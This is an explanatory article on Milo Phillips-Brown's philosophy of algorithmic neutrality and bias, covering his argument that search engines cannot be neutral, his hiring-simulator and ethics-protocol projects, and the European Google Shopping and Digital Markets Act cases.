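# Milo Phillips-Brown on algorithmic bias and the ethics of technology design

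## Who Milo Phillips-Brown is and what the work addresses

Milo Phillips-Brown is a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who works on the ethics of technology. He writes about what it means to call an algorithm neutral or biased. He and his colleagues have also built tools that help engineers and managers notice the ethical side of decisions that look purely technical.

Banks now use predictive software to judge who will repay a loan, hospitals use it in diagnosis, and child-protection agencies use risk scores when choosing which families a social worker should visit. In *Algorithmic bias*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) collect cases where this has gone badly. For instance, face recognition works less well for people with darker skin, and some models of reoffending rate people of colour as much riskier than their white counterparts. Technology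 companies often answer such criticism by saying that their systems are neutral, and their critics reply that no algorithm is. In much of his work, Phillips-Brown tries to explain what each side could mean and what a designer should do.

### Career

Phillips-Brown earned his PhD at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and stayed on as a postdoctoral fellow in the ethics of technology. His thesis, *What it means to want* (2019), was about desire and the language people use to report it. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' publications, lists papers by him on this subject up to 2025.

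The postdoctoral post explains much of what followed, because it brought him into early contact with engineers through their coursework. According to *3 Questions*, a March 2020 MIT News interview with him and Marion Boulicault, then a doctoral student in philosophy, he was working with professors of computer science, brain science and engineering to put ethics into their classes, and he taught a philosophy course on technology. He also sat on the advisory board of MIT's programme in Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing. At the same time, he held a research fellowship in digital ethics and governance at the Jain Family Institute, a research organisation in New York City.

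He then became an associate professor at Oxford, in a post that spanned philosophy and computer science, and a tutorial fellow of Jesus College. He also worked at the university's Institute for Ethics in AI. He is now Lecturer in Philosophy at the University of Edinburgh, according to the university's *Milo Phillips-Brown* page, which lists Oxford as a past position. He was signing papers from Edinburgh by March 2024. The Jain Family Institute's *Milo Phillips-Brown* page, which lists him as a senior fellow emeritus, is out of date and still lists the Oxford posts as current.

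### Algorithmic systems, target variables, bias and fairness

An *algorithmic system* is software that ranks, scores, classifies or recommends, together with the design choices that determine its results. A search engine, for example, includes both the code that orders web pages and the decision to count a page about a famous hurricane as more relevant than a page about an obscure one. The definition includes design choices because code alone does not determine whether a system treats people badly. Fazelpour and Danks point out that the same algorithm for supporting students could be unbiased at one university and biased at another.

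Many of these systems are machine-learning models. Developers give a program records of past cases, and the program fits a statistical pattern that lets it predict some quantity, called the *target variable*, for new cases. A bank that wants to predict loan defaults can easily choose a target variable, since a borrower either defaults or does not. An employer who wants to predict which applicants will make good employees must first decide what "good" means. *FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) uses this as its main example. The employer could choose sales, years until promotion, length of stay at the company, or a manager's opinion. All of these are measurable, but they are stand-ins for a vague notion about which reasonable people disagree, and they will not all pick out the same applicants.

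In everyday speech, calling something biased is an accusation. Fazelpour and Danks use "bias" more neutrally, for any systematic deviation from a standard, so the kind of bias depends on the standard. Bathroom scales that always read two kilos heavy have a statistical bias, but they treat no one unjustly. Moral bias is deviation from a moral standard, as when a prediction about a student depends on her gender in a way it should not.

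A system can be morally biased without being statistically biased. Suppose a university has long treated its minority students badly, and their results have suffered. A model that faithfully reproduces the university's records has no statistical bias relative to those records. It will still predict a lower chance of success for minority applicants, because of how the university has treated minority students and not because of the applicants themselves. Making the model more accurate, which engineers know how to do, would not address the complaint of an applicant it rejected.

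*Fairness between groups* concerns how a system treats one group compared with another, such as men and women. The simplest comparison is of selection rates. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the software shortlists 20 of the men and 10 of the women, the rates are 20% and 10%. But equal selection rates may not be enough for fairness. Suppose 40 of the men and 20 of the women would do the job well, and the software shortlists 20 capable people from each group. Both selection rates are now 20%, but the true positive rate (the share of suitable people the system picks) is 100% for women and 50% for men. We can't decide which comparison should count by arithmetic alone.

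The choice of target variable can change such numbers before anyone collects data. Fazelpour and Danks give the example of a university that predicts "student success" to decide on admissions or financial aid. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, they may lose places or aid under a model that predicts first-year grades, but not under one that predicts second-year grades. Lawyers call this kind of effect disparate impact. If the university uses the same predictions to decide who should get extra support, these students may benefit.

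### Three bodies of work and the idea behind them

Phillips-Brown (2023) argues in *Algorithmic neutrality*, forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, that a system is neutral only if values other than its aim play no role in how it delivers its results, and that most systems with power over people's lives cannot meet that condition. He created FairTargetSim, a free online simulator, with Dalia Gala and Naman Goel of Oxford, Carina Prunkl of Utrecht University, and Laura Alvarez Jubete, medb corcoran and Ray Eitel-Porter of the consulting company Accenture. Users define "good employee" in two ways and compare the applicants whom the two resulting models select. He and the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques also wrote the Ethical Computing Protocol, a step-by-step method for thinking through the ethics of a design. It is called the Ethics Protocol in MIT courses, and Booth, Phillips-Brown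 and Jaques (2020), in *Ethics Protocol*, present it to computing students as a way of designing responsibly.

These share the idea that technical choices carry values, so people should make them knowingly. Gala and colleagues apply this idea to hiring when they call defining a "good" employee a value-laden process. Serena Booth, who taught the protocol at MIT, similarly said on Chalk Radio, a podcast from MIT's open-courseware service, that the goal is for students to identify "value-laden decision points" in their engineering work and make better choices at those points.

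Fazelpour and Danks argue that developers almost always tune an algorithm to succeed by some measure, and that whoever picks the measure has already decided that some kinds of performance matter more than others. This is their reply to the objection that an algorithm is only mathematics, so any harm that comes of it is the fault of whoever used it, as with a hammer. A defender of the objection could answer that these values belong to the developer, not the mathematics. That may be true, but it matters little once the design choices count as part of the system.

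Fazelpour and Danks observe that people with different values can sometimes support the same policy. For example, a councillor who wants less traffic and another who wants cleaner air can both vote for a bus lane. But developers with different values will almost always end up with different objective functions (the formula that a learning program tries to maximise), and so with different models. This makes the matter more pressing for software than for ordinary politics, because small disagreements that a committee could leave unresolved affect the product.

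The second half, that someone should make the choices knowingly, rests on different support. Part of it is moral, because people who shape the prospects of job applicants or patients owe them some thought. Part of it is a prediction that designers who notice a choice will choose better. Booth expects improvement "just through being more informed and deliberate". That is plausible, but conceptual analysis cannot establish a claim about behaviour. A manager who learns that one definition of "good employee" favours men could use that knowledge to reduce the bias or to preserve it.

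In the MIT interview, Boulicault and Phillips-Brown argue that ethical and political questions come up at every step of making a technology, including the decision whether to make it at all. They reject the model in which an engineer builds something and only then thinks "let's check for ethical issues". An audit of a finished product would come too late for many of these questions.

### Funding and collaborators

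Accenture is connected to two of the three projects. Phillips-Brown states in his acknowledgements that a gift from the company funded the work on *Algorithmic neutrality*, and three of the seven people who wrote the simulator paper gave Accenture as their affiliation. He thanks those three, along with Gala, Prunkl, Jaques and Booth, for conversations and comments on the neutrality paper, and he singles out the Jain Family Institute's digital ethics team for years of guidance.

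Accenture advises other businesses on technology, so it has a commercial interest in the view that firms need to think harder about their algorithms. That interest matters little for the argument about neutrality, because anyone can check its steps without trusting the funder. The simulator's code is also public. The interest would matter more if someone claimed that the simulator improves hiring in practice, but Gala and colleagues do not claim to have tested that, and they leave studies of how it affects its users to future work.

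### The public record on AI safety and regulation

A search of the public record up to December 2026, including his publication list and notices of his talks, found no statement by Phillips-Brown on AI alignment or catastrophic risk from AI, and no proposal for regulating AI. *Algorithmic neutrality* opens with the European Union's €2.42 billion fine against Google for favouring its own shopping service, and it quotes US Supreme Court justices on whether YouTube's recommendations are neutral. But Phillips-Brown says in the paper that policy is not his concern, and he leaves open whether search neutrality could work as a rule for regulators.

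He has also spoken and written on related subjects. In November 2020 he discussed ethics in AI education with Peter Millican, Max Van Kleek and Helena Webb, and a recording is on the Oxford Podcasts' *Milo Phillips-Brown* page. PhilPeople lists a 2023 chapter he wrote with Boulicault, the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal and two others on the responsible design of robots that form relationships with children.

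Phillips-Brown comes closest to a statement about the risks of AI in a two-page commentary he wrote with three co-authors for the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) replies to Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, who hold that doctors may trust software whose workings nobody can inspect, provided it is reliable. On their view, a doctor can be justified in believing a diagnosis without knowing how the program reached it. Phillips-Brown and his co-authors grant much of this but still find reasons for fear.

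One reason is that good grounds for believing something may not be good grounds for acting on it. A doctor may have good grounds to believe that a patient has cancer but not to give chemotherapy, because that decision also depends on what the patient cares about. If an opaque program recommends chemotherapy, the doctor and patient cannot tell how it weighs a longer life against the pain of treatment, so the patient's consent is less informed. Véliz and colleagues also worry about automation complacency, the tendency to trust a machine more than its record deserves. They say it is an open empirical question whether opaque programs make this worse than transparent ones do.

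Their most concrete argument is that a diagnostic program can become less accurate as conditions change. In their example, a program works well in a district with a toxic factory. When a scan is doubtful, the program is more likely to diagnose serious cancer in patients with that postcode, which is right because the factory raises their risk. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the program still makes the same adjustment, so surgeons remove tumours that would never have done any harm. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, can expose such overtreatment. That seems too strong, since a hospital might notice that the factory had closed and retrain the model. But such overtreatment is hard to detect, because once a tumour is removed, nobody learns what it would have done. The cases in the commentary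 are thought experiments, and it gives no figures on how often such failures happen.

In May 2023 Phillips-Brown returned to the reliability of machines in a seminar at Oxford. In *Noise*, Phillips-Brown and Prunkl (2023) responded to the book of the same name by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. The book defines noise as unwanted variability in judgement, such as when a judge sentences defendants who ought to receive the same sentence harshly on some days and leniently on others. Kahneman and his co-authors argued that algorithms are free of noise because many of them compute the same function every time. Phillips-Brown and Prunkl replied that computing the same function every time does not always produce the consistency people want.

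An invented case shows how the two could differ. A program always gives the same score for the same file, and it scores two defendants who deserve the same sentence. Their files differ in one detail irrelevant to guilt or danger, perhaps the day of the arrest, and the program gives that detail some weight. Neither score would change if the program ran again, yet it treats the two defendants differently for no good reason. A defender of the book could call this bias, since the error is systematic and repeats. The disagreement is then about whether "unwanted variability" means variation between runs on one case or between cases that deserve the same answer.

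## Testing whether an algorithm can be neutral

When a company says that its software is neutral, Phillips-Brown's definition gives anyone a way to check the claim in three steps:

1. Name the aim of that kind of system. For a search engine, it is relevance.
2. List the external values that could affect the results, such as the operator's profit, public safety or social justice.
3. Ask whether the aim alone settles every result. If it does not, something else has to, and the system is not neutral.

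He argues that search engines fail at the last step and that better engineering would not fix this. Passing every step would not prove a system neutral either, because the definition states only a necessary condition. An operator could still push the results away from those the aim determines.

### Value-freedom in science

The definition comes from an older debate about whether science can be free of values. On the standard account, science is neutral only if non-epistemic values play no role in how scientists do the core parts of their work. Epistemic values, such as consistency and fit with observation, lead towards the truth, while non-epistemic values, such as a funder's profits, do not. Gathering evidence is a core part but applying for grants is not, so a chemist who picks a topic because there is money in it may still do neutral science.

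Phillips-Brown imagines a scientist who finds evidence that a pandemic virus came from a great power's laboratory and discards it because she fears a war. Another scientist takes money from a tobacco company and disregards signs that smoking causes cancer. The first scientist has a much better motive, but neither scientist is neutral. According to Phillips-Brown, this is because science aims at truth, and in both cases something other than truth affected how the scientist handled the evidence.

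The same explanation works outside science. A tour guide whose job is to show visitors the local sights is not neutral if he keeps steering them to shops that pay him a commission. Many photocopiers will not copy banknotes, so they do not copy neutrally, although few people would object to this.

The version for search engines replaces truth with relevance, so no value except relevance may affect the order of the pages. Google and its opponents already talk this way. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the US Congress in 2018 that the company delivers results neutrally, based on the keyword and on what it can assess as most relevant. Campaigners who fought Google over its shopping results demanded rankings based solely on relevance.

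### What a system is for

An obvious objection is that Google's search engine aims to make money. Phillips-Brown answers with a distinction from the philosopher Jessie Munton. A *conceptual aim* is part of what makes something a search engine, and a *contingent aim* is anything else a particular operator wants from it. A photocopier that does not copy banknotes is still a photocopier, and its conceptual aim is still copying.

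If operators could choose the aim by which their system is judged, any of them could make it neutral by declaration. A company that ranked its own products first would only have to announce that its aim was "relevance plus our sales". Somebody therefore has to say what each kind of system is for, and Phillips-Brown leaves the general theory of what artefacts are for to others. Relevance is an easy answer for search, but a social media feed is harder, since people may disagree about whether it exists to show them what interests them or to keep them informed. He also notes that an aim can itself favour some groups or ways of life, which his definition does not cover because it takes the aim as given.

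Phillips-Brown finds the same idea in the oral argument of *Gonzalez v. Google*, a 2023 US Supreme Court case that partly concerned whether YouTube's recommendations gave an advantage to videos favouring the jihadist group ISIS. Justice Clarence Thomas said that a user interested in pilaf from Uzbekistan gets recipes for that and not for pilaf from Louisiana, and his question suggested that a program that treats ISIS videos the same way is neutral. Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a company that worked with ISIS to build a program for finding recruits, and called that collusion. On Phillips-Brown's reading, both justices assume that recommendations exist to serve users' interests and that a program stops being neutral when another goal shapes it. These were remarks from the bench and not a ruling, so they are evidence only of how people use the word "neutral".

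Thomas's description may be too generous to YouTube. Stinson (2022) notes in *Fuck the Algorithm* that YouTube tuned its recommendations for engagement, measured by things like watch time and clicks, and not for users' satisfaction. If the conceptual aim is to serve users' interests, a program that keeps people watching in order to sell advertisements already contains an external value, even apart from the ISIS example. But Stinson allows that engagement may once have looked like a reasonable stand-in for satisfaction. In that case, the engineers had the right aim but measured it badly.

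### Why relevance cannot settle every ranking

The argument that search neutrality is impossible goes as follows:

1. Relevance has several dimensions.
2. One page can be ahead on some dimensions and behind on others, and for some searches no way of weighting the dimensions is the correct one.
3. Where no weighting is correct, neither page is more relevant overall, and they are not equally relevant either. They are *incomparable*.
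4. The search engine still has to put one of them first.
5. Relevance cannot make that choice, so an external value must.
6. A search engine is neutral only if external values play no role in its rankings, so no search engine is neutral.

Phillips-Brown introduces incomparability with an example from basketball. Jack dribbles better than Nashid, Nashid shoots better than Jack, and there may be no answer to who is the more skilled player. This differs from a tie because, if they were exactly tied, a tiny improvement in Jack's dribbling would make him the better player, and such an improvement does not seem to do that here.

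His main example is a search for the word "hurricane". He names four dimensions of relevance: what a page is about, how salient its topics are, how similar they are to the search term, and how much information it gives. He says there are surely more. Suppose page A explains in detail how hurricanes form, but its example is Hurricane Hortense, which few people remember, while page B briefly discusses Hurricane Katrina. The following scores out of ten are invented and cover only two of the four dimensions to keep the sums short.

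| | Informativeness | Salience | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Total with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Page B | 3 | 9 | 5.4 | 6.6 |

An engineer who gives informativeness a weight of 0.6 ranks page A first, and one who gives it 0.4 ranks page B first. The order flips at a weight of 7/13, or about 0.54. The two engineers may agree about everything on both pages, and neither has misunderstood the word "relevant". The scores also depend on a choice, because somebody decided that nine points of informativeness should count as much as nine points of salience.

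Relevance alone is enough to rank many pairs of pages. Phillips-Brown gives the example of a search for LeBron James, where pages about the basketball player are more relevant than Phillips-Brown's own academic website on every dimension, so every weighting gives the same order. The argument therefore shows that external values must supplement relevance when it doesn't settle the order, but not that they must ever override it.

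### The searcher's purpose and the random draw

Someone might reply that the searcher supplies the missing weights. Phillips-Brown agrees that relevance depends on what the searcher wants to know, and he borrows a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a prison priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered that banks were where the money was. Someone who typed the priest's question into a search engine with the priest's purpose would want pages about Sutton's character or religious background, while someone with Sutton's purpose would want pages about how much money banks hold and how likely robbers are to go to prison.

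But some searchers have no purpose that fixes the weights. A child who types "hurricanes" out of curiosity has no particular fact in mind, so her purpose doesn't determine how much salience should count. The argument requires only that some searches are like this one. Phillips-Brown suspects that many are partly exploratory, though he gives no figures. He says his argument also applies to search engines that use generative AI to write an answer instead of listing links. The problem may be worse there, because users can still see a link in second place but can't see a fact that the answer leaves out.

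Another reply is to choose the weighting at random, since drawing lots seems neutral. Phillips-Brown asks what the lots should be drawn among. Suppose two Democrats and four Republicans are running for president and a newspaper can interview only one of them.

- If it draws among the six candidates, each has a one-in-six chance. The interview goes to a Democrat with probability 2/6 and to a Republican with probability 4/6.
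- If it first draws between the parties, each party has a one-in-two chance. Each Democrat then has a one-in-four chance and each Republican a one-in-eight chance.

The newspaper can be neutral between candidates or between parties, but not both. The two hurricane pages raise the same difficulty. Page A comes first 6/13 of the time, or about 46%, if the engine chooses the weight on informativeness uniformly at random between 0 and 1, but half the time if it tosses a coin between the pages.

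This reply is incomplete because it shows only that no lottery is even-handed in every respect. The definition concerns whether an external value plays a role, and a newspaper might draw among six names only because it had a list of six. To complete the reply, Phillips-Brown would need to add that choosing which options to draw among always expresses a value.

### Risk categories and joint aims

Other aims besides relevance also leave results open. Phillips-Brown describes software that sorts foster children by their risk of abuse if they return to their original families. He notes that the human services department in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses similar software. The program labels each child as low, medium or high risk, and somebody has to decide where "high" begins. The threshold could be 10%, 20%, 21% or 50%, and the aim of sorting children by risk gives no reason to choose one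 over another.

A second case is software for deciding whether to hold a defendant in jail before trial. Courts are supposed to consider both the risk that a defendant would commit a crime if released and the risk that he would fail to appear in court, and the program combines these into one score. In an invented example, one defendant has a 30% chance of committing a crime and a 10% chance of failing to appear, and another has chances of 25% and 16%. If the two risks have equal weight, the second defendant scores higher, at 20.5 against 20. If the risk of a crime has a weight of 0.6 and the risk of failing to appear has a weight of 0.4, the first scores higher, at 22 against 21.4.

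Phillips-Brown credits Fazelpour and Danks with a similar point about joint aims. They report a mathematical version of it from research on fairness. When the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another, no model can have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions for the two groups, except in special cases such as perfect prediction, so a team that wants both has to decide which matters more.

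Engineers can avoid some of these choices by reporting less processed results. The foster-care program could report 21% instead of "high", and the pre-trial program could report two risks instead of one score. Philosophers of science have similarly answered the claim that accepting a hypothesis always involves a value judgement by saying that scientists can state how probable the hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. The caseworker or judge would then make the value judgement, so the software might be neutral even though the decision was not. A search engine cannot do this as easily, because it has to list pages in some order.

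### Whether incomparable pages exist

Phillips-Brown says that most theorists accept incomparability, and he needs only the weak claim that having several dimensions sometimes produces incomparability. He mentions that the philosophers Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl disagree, but does not answer them. In *The Case for Comparability* (2023), they defend the principle that if two things can be ranked for some quality at all, one has at least as much of it as the other. On that view, Jack is more skilled than Nashid, Nashid is more skilled than Jack, or they are exactly equal, even if nobody can tell which.

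This would damage the argument more than a passing mention suggests. If there is always a fact about which page is more relevant, an engineer who picks a weight of 0.6 may be estimating that fact, as a scientist estimates a quantity she can't measure exactly. The engineer could get it wrong without any external value playing a role. A company would still have to break exact ties, but otherwise it could be neutral even when it was mistaken. The same objection applies to the foster-care example if "high risk" has a precise but unknown boundary.

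It is hard to believe, though, that the ordinary meaning of "relevant" determines exactly how to weigh informativeness against salience. Anyone who rejects incomparability has to accept that it does, or find something else that does. That is a reason to side with Phillips-Brown, but his conclusion still depends on incomparability, which is contested, and calling neutrality impossible makes the conclusion sound more secure than it is.

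### From a gap to a value

The argument also assumes that when relevance does not determine a ranking, a value does. Suppose an engineer gives informativeness and salience equal weight because 0.5 was already in the code. Relevance did not determine the ranking, but it is not obvious which value did.

Phillips-Brown could say that convenience is a value, because saving an engineer's time is worth something and has nothing to do with relevance. This preserves the conclusion but makes it much milder, since "No search engine is neutral" would then apply to a company that never thought about its weights as well as one that set them to raise its profits. Weights set purely out of habit are even harder to account for, since the engineer may have had no reason at all for choosing them.

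Johnson (2023), in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, also argues from a gap to the presence of values. She asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no worldly interests could build a value-free learning program. Her gap is between the data and the conclusions a program draws from them, whereas Phillips-Brown's is between a system's aim and its results. Any finite set of data fits more than one general pattern, so the program needs assumptions that the data do not contain. An engineer who wanted to avoid social values might allow only epistemic assumptions, such as a preference for simple patterns. Johnson draws on feminist philosophy of science to argue that nobody can cleanly separate these from social values.

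Sterkenburg recounts one of Johnson's examples in *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft dated December 2025. Regulators approved a sleeping drug although its trials had ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism, and women took doses that were too high. It was simpler to assume that everyone's body worked like a man's, but that simplifying assumption involved social values. If Johnson is right, Phillips-Brown's distinction between internal and external values is also less clear than it looks. Salience seems to be part of relevance, yet Hurricane Katrina is salient partly because of what journalists chose to cover.

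Sterkenburg replies to Johnson, and to a related argument by Ravit Dotan, that it is often too quick to infer from a gap in the evidence that a social value fills it, because engineers can also fill the gap with beliefs about the subject. For example, they can build what they know about images of digits into a program that reads handwritten digits, to make it more accurate. He grants that other considerations also affect these choices, such as which assumptions make the mathematics manageable, so he does not claim that learning programs are value-free.

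This reply weakens Johnson's argument more than Phillips-Brown's. An example from Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* (2024) helps explain why. The flat pattern of light on the retina fits many possible scenes, and the human visual system picks one by assuming that light comes from above. That assumption is not a value, and it usually works because the sun is overhead. It would be wrong for deep-sea creatures, whose light might come from below. But if relevance has no correct weighting, no fact like the direction of light could make a weight of 0.6 right or wrong.

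Sterkenburg also uses a distinction from the philosopher Zina Ward that helps with the case of the engineer who left 0.5 in the code. Values can be among the causes of a choice, but this is true of nearly everything people build and so shows little. They can be the reasons that moved someone to choose, but this engineer had no such reasons. They can also be reasons that would justify the choice. If the owner of a page that fell in the rankings asks why salience counts for half, the company has to appeal to something besides relevance to justify the ranking, because relevance allows other weights. Phillips-Brown's argument is more convincing in this form, but it then supports a different definition, on which a system is neutral only if its operator can justify the results without external values.

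Fazelpour and Danks, and also Stinson, argue that algorithms carry values, on grounds that do not depend on this step. Fazelpour and Danks think values enter partly through the choice to use an algorithm in some area of life at all, because that choice treats the decisions the algorithm makes possible as important. Phillips-Brown's test does not examine that choice. Stinson uses a definition of bias based on outcomes, whatever the designers intended. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area sorted children into online classes by surname and then ran short of teachers. Alphabetical order is about as close to a choice made from habit as one could find, but because of it, children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons.

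Stinson makes a similar criticism of the common practice of training models to maximise average accuracy, which tends to favour the majority. Suppose a model serves 900 people from one group and 100 from another (the numbers are invented). One version is right for 98% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller, or 94.2% overall. Another is right for 93% of both groups. A developer who maximises the average will choose the first without thinking about the smaller group, although the aim of predicting accurately does not determine whether accuracy should be measured by an average.

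## Judging complaints of bias and defining what a hiring algorithm predicts

If external values affect every search engine's results, saying that they affect Google's is a weak complaint. On Phillips-Brown's account, a critic has to be more specific and should first ask whether an external value *overrides* the system's aim or *supplements* it. A value overrides relevance when it puts a less relevant page above a more relevant one, and supplements relevance when it decides the order of two pages that are incomparable in relevance. The critic then has to name the value and ask whether it should play that role.

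### Child abuse material and suicide prevention

A search engine that refuses to return child abuse material overrides relevance, because some searchers want exactly that material. Phillips-Brown presumes that this refusal is good. He asks how far relevance is worth pursuing, given what we sacrifice for it. It is not worth pursuing if children are abused as a result.

The same question is harder for antisemitic websites, which are relevant to people who want to read them. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann noted that critics had attacked Google both for showing such sites to American users and for not showing them to German users. Grimmelmann thinks that telling users what they should see seriously intrudes on their autonomy, but the German government disagrees. Phillips-Brown does not take a side, because the answer depends on how search engines fit into a particular society.

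A search for the word "suicide" can be a case of supplementing. Some pages about how to end one's life may be incomparable in relevance with pages that dissuade people from doing so. If the operator ranks the dissuading pages first, it uses the value of preserving life to choose the order. Phillips-Brown compares this to a grocery shop that puts healthy cereal at eye level, which nudges customers without removing any cereal.

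But a shopper can easily see the other cereals, whereas few searchers look far down a list of results. Phillips-Brown himself repeats a search-industry joke about how rarely people look at the second page of Google. A nudge in a ranking can therefore come close to removal, so the value behind it needs to be a good one, as preserving life surely is. The classification also depends on the searcher's purpose. If someone is looking for methods, the pages about methods are more relevant, and ranking prevention pages first overrides relevance.

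### Google Shopping and Foundem

Adam and Shivaun Raff started Foundem, a price-comparison site, in 2005. On 26 June 2006 Google changed its algorithm, and Foundem fell from the top three results to positions in the 70s. It stayed near the top on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine. Phillips-Brown takes this as a sign that the site's quality had not dropped. That is reasonable evidence, but it does not prove that Google overrode relevance, because two search engines can weigh the dimensions of relevance differently without either being mistaken.

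The Raffs' campaign helped lead the European Commission to fine Google in 2017. In September 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Google's final appeal, as it announced in *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*. Google had shown its own shopping results prominently, in boxes with pictures, while competing services appeared as plain blue links that its algorithms could also push down the page.

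Phillips-Brown treats this as a case of profit overriding relevance, on the grounds that Google put its own products above more relevant ones for financial gain. The court based its reasoning on unequal treatment. Google would have treated its rivals just as unequally if their pages had been incomparable with its own in relevance and it had used profit only to decide the order. So a regulator may not need to settle whether a value overrode relevance or supplemented it, which would require a way to measure relevance.

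The court also said that a dominant company does not always act improperly when it favours its own services. It ruled against Google because of the market's characteristics and the circumstances of the case. Phillips-Brown likewise holds that departing from neutrality is not wrong in itself.

A newer European law, the Digital Markets Act, makes less allowance for circumstances. It forbids "gatekeepers", the large platforms that the European Commission has designated, from ranking their own services more favourably than those of others. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million under this rule, according to *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* lists comparison shopping among the services that Google favoured, along with flights, trains and lodging. Google can appeal, and it has started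 testing changes to its results, some of which the Commission calls substantial progress.

Foundem's own case in Britain ended four days later, when the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Consent Order (Withdrawal)* (2026) dismissed the claim at the request of both sides, who had reached a confidential agreement. The tribunal did not rule on the dispute or settle why Foundem fell in the rankings in 2006.

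### Neutrality and fairness

Google Shopping was neither neutral nor fair, and cases like it make neutrality and fairness easy to confuse. To separate them, Phillips-Brown imagines a market split among forty search engines, each with a share of less than 3%. Some rank their own products above more relevant pages and tell users this. Drawing on the legal scholar Eric Goldman, he suggests that these engines may be acting fairly even though they are not neutral, because people can decide whether to use them.

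This is more convincing for searchers than for sellers. If all forty search engines favoured their operators' products, a small company without its own search engine would rank below those products on every one. Phillips-Brown distinguishes the fairness of a market from the fairness of each operator's behaviour, so he could still say that no single operator had wronged the seller, but the seller would have just as much trouble finding customers.

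His other example is "positive action" in British employment law, where an employer choosing between two equally qualified applicants favours the one from a disadvantaged group. A search engine could similarly supplement relevance with social justice, ranking a black-owned business above a white-owned one whenever their pages are tied or incomparable in relevance. Phillips-Brown presumes that this is sometimes fair, and he infers that a neutral search engine, if one could exist, would be unfair in those cases because it would not do this.

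The inference is too quick, because it can be fair to do something without being unfair not to do it. An employer who tosses a coin between two equally good applicants has not obviously wronged either of them, even if positive action would also have been fair. To show that neutrality can be unfair, Phillips-Brown needs a case in which fairness requires positive action rather than merely permits it.

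### Which complaints of bias can succeed

The philosopher Louise Antony asked what people are complaining about if bias is everywhere and nobody can eliminate it. Phillips-Brown answers that one kind of bias, overriding, is avoidable. People who complain that Google ranked its own products above more relevant pages are objecting to something the company could have avoided. A complaint about overriding may still fail because the overriding is justified, as it is in a filter for child abuse material.

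Critics of supplementing are asking for something impossible if they want no external values to decide between incomparable pages. But they can ask the operator to use different values. For example, an operator that always decides in favour of its own profits could instead favour small businesses or public health.

Phillips-Brown uses this distinction against the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie. In 2014 Gillespie argued that calling a search algorithm biased implies that an unbiased judgement of relevance exists. He held that no such judgement is available, so disputes about bias have no firm basis. Phillips-Brown replies that unbiased judgements often are available, as in the search for LeBron James, where any weighting puts pages about the player first. He is cautious about this reply because Gillespie does not explain what "un-biased" means.

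Gillespie could answer that people rarely argue about cases as easy as that one. The reply would then have to rest on the harder cases, where it is stronger. A critic who objects to letting profits decide between two incomparable pages needs a reason to prefer another way of deciding, but does not need to know the correct order. Safiya Noble's finding that search engines returned sexualised results for "Black girls", even to people who were not looking for them, supports a similar complaint, because search engines could have left those results out.

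These definitions of "bias" are so broad that a filter protecting children makes a search engine "overriding biased". *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* opposes purely descriptive uses of the word in moral debate, because people hear it as an accusation. In its example, a bank's algorithm lends less often to an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, but the minority does worse on those measures because of discrimination elsewhere. Some people would call the algorithm biased because it adds to racial inequality, and others would say it predicts repayment accurately.

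On Phillips-Brown's approach, the bank's critics are asking for social justice to override the aim of predicting repayment, and the two sides can argue about whether it should. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* sets a stricter condition. In law, policy and activism, people may make a moral demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. Disagreement counts as reasonable if it would survive perfect reasoning and equally good evidence. When there is such disagreement, the least demanding of the reasonable moral theories applies.

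That rule would stop activists from imposing a contested idea of justice on the bank, but it would also favour whatever the bank already does, since people often disagree about justice. The point about the word "biased" is harder to dismiss, because a critic can make the whole complaint without it by saying "your profits decide which of these pages comes first, and they should not".

### Global and local neutrality

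Phillips-Brown calls *global* neutrality impossible, meaning neutrality in which no external value of any kind affects the results. A company could retreat to *local* neutrality, which excludes only values of a certain kind. For example, a search engine can be locally neutral about politics, which means that political values don't affect its rankings. The search neutrality movement could likewise demand that the operator's financial interests play no role. The Digital Markets Act in effect requires something close to this. The Commission is now discussing with Google how the July 2026 decision applies to its AI-written search answers.

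People may still have a fair complaint about a locally neutral algorithm. Phillips-Brown imagines a search engine whose operators have no political motives but give a lot of weight to salience. The P Party, a minority party that few people have heard of, ranks low because its pages are less salient, which makes it harder for people to hear of the party. The Q Party also ranks low, but its pages are less relevant than its rivals' however the operators weigh the dimensions.

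Some invented scores show the difference. A rival party's page gets 5 out of 10 for informativeness and 8 for salience.

| | Informativeness | Salience | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's page | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| P Party's page | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Q Party's page | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

The P Party can say that the operator could just as well have chosen weights that put its page first, but the Q Party cannot, because its rival is ahead on both dimensions.

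A company that truthfully says it has no political motives has answered only part of the charge of bias, because its weights may still favour some parties. Phillips-Brown says that Google would have to do the "messy work" of showing that they do not. He suspects that every weighting gives some party an advantage, though he leaves this for future work to establish. If he is right, some party will always be in the P Party's position, so having standing to complain can mean only that the operator owes the party a reason for the weights, not that it must change them.

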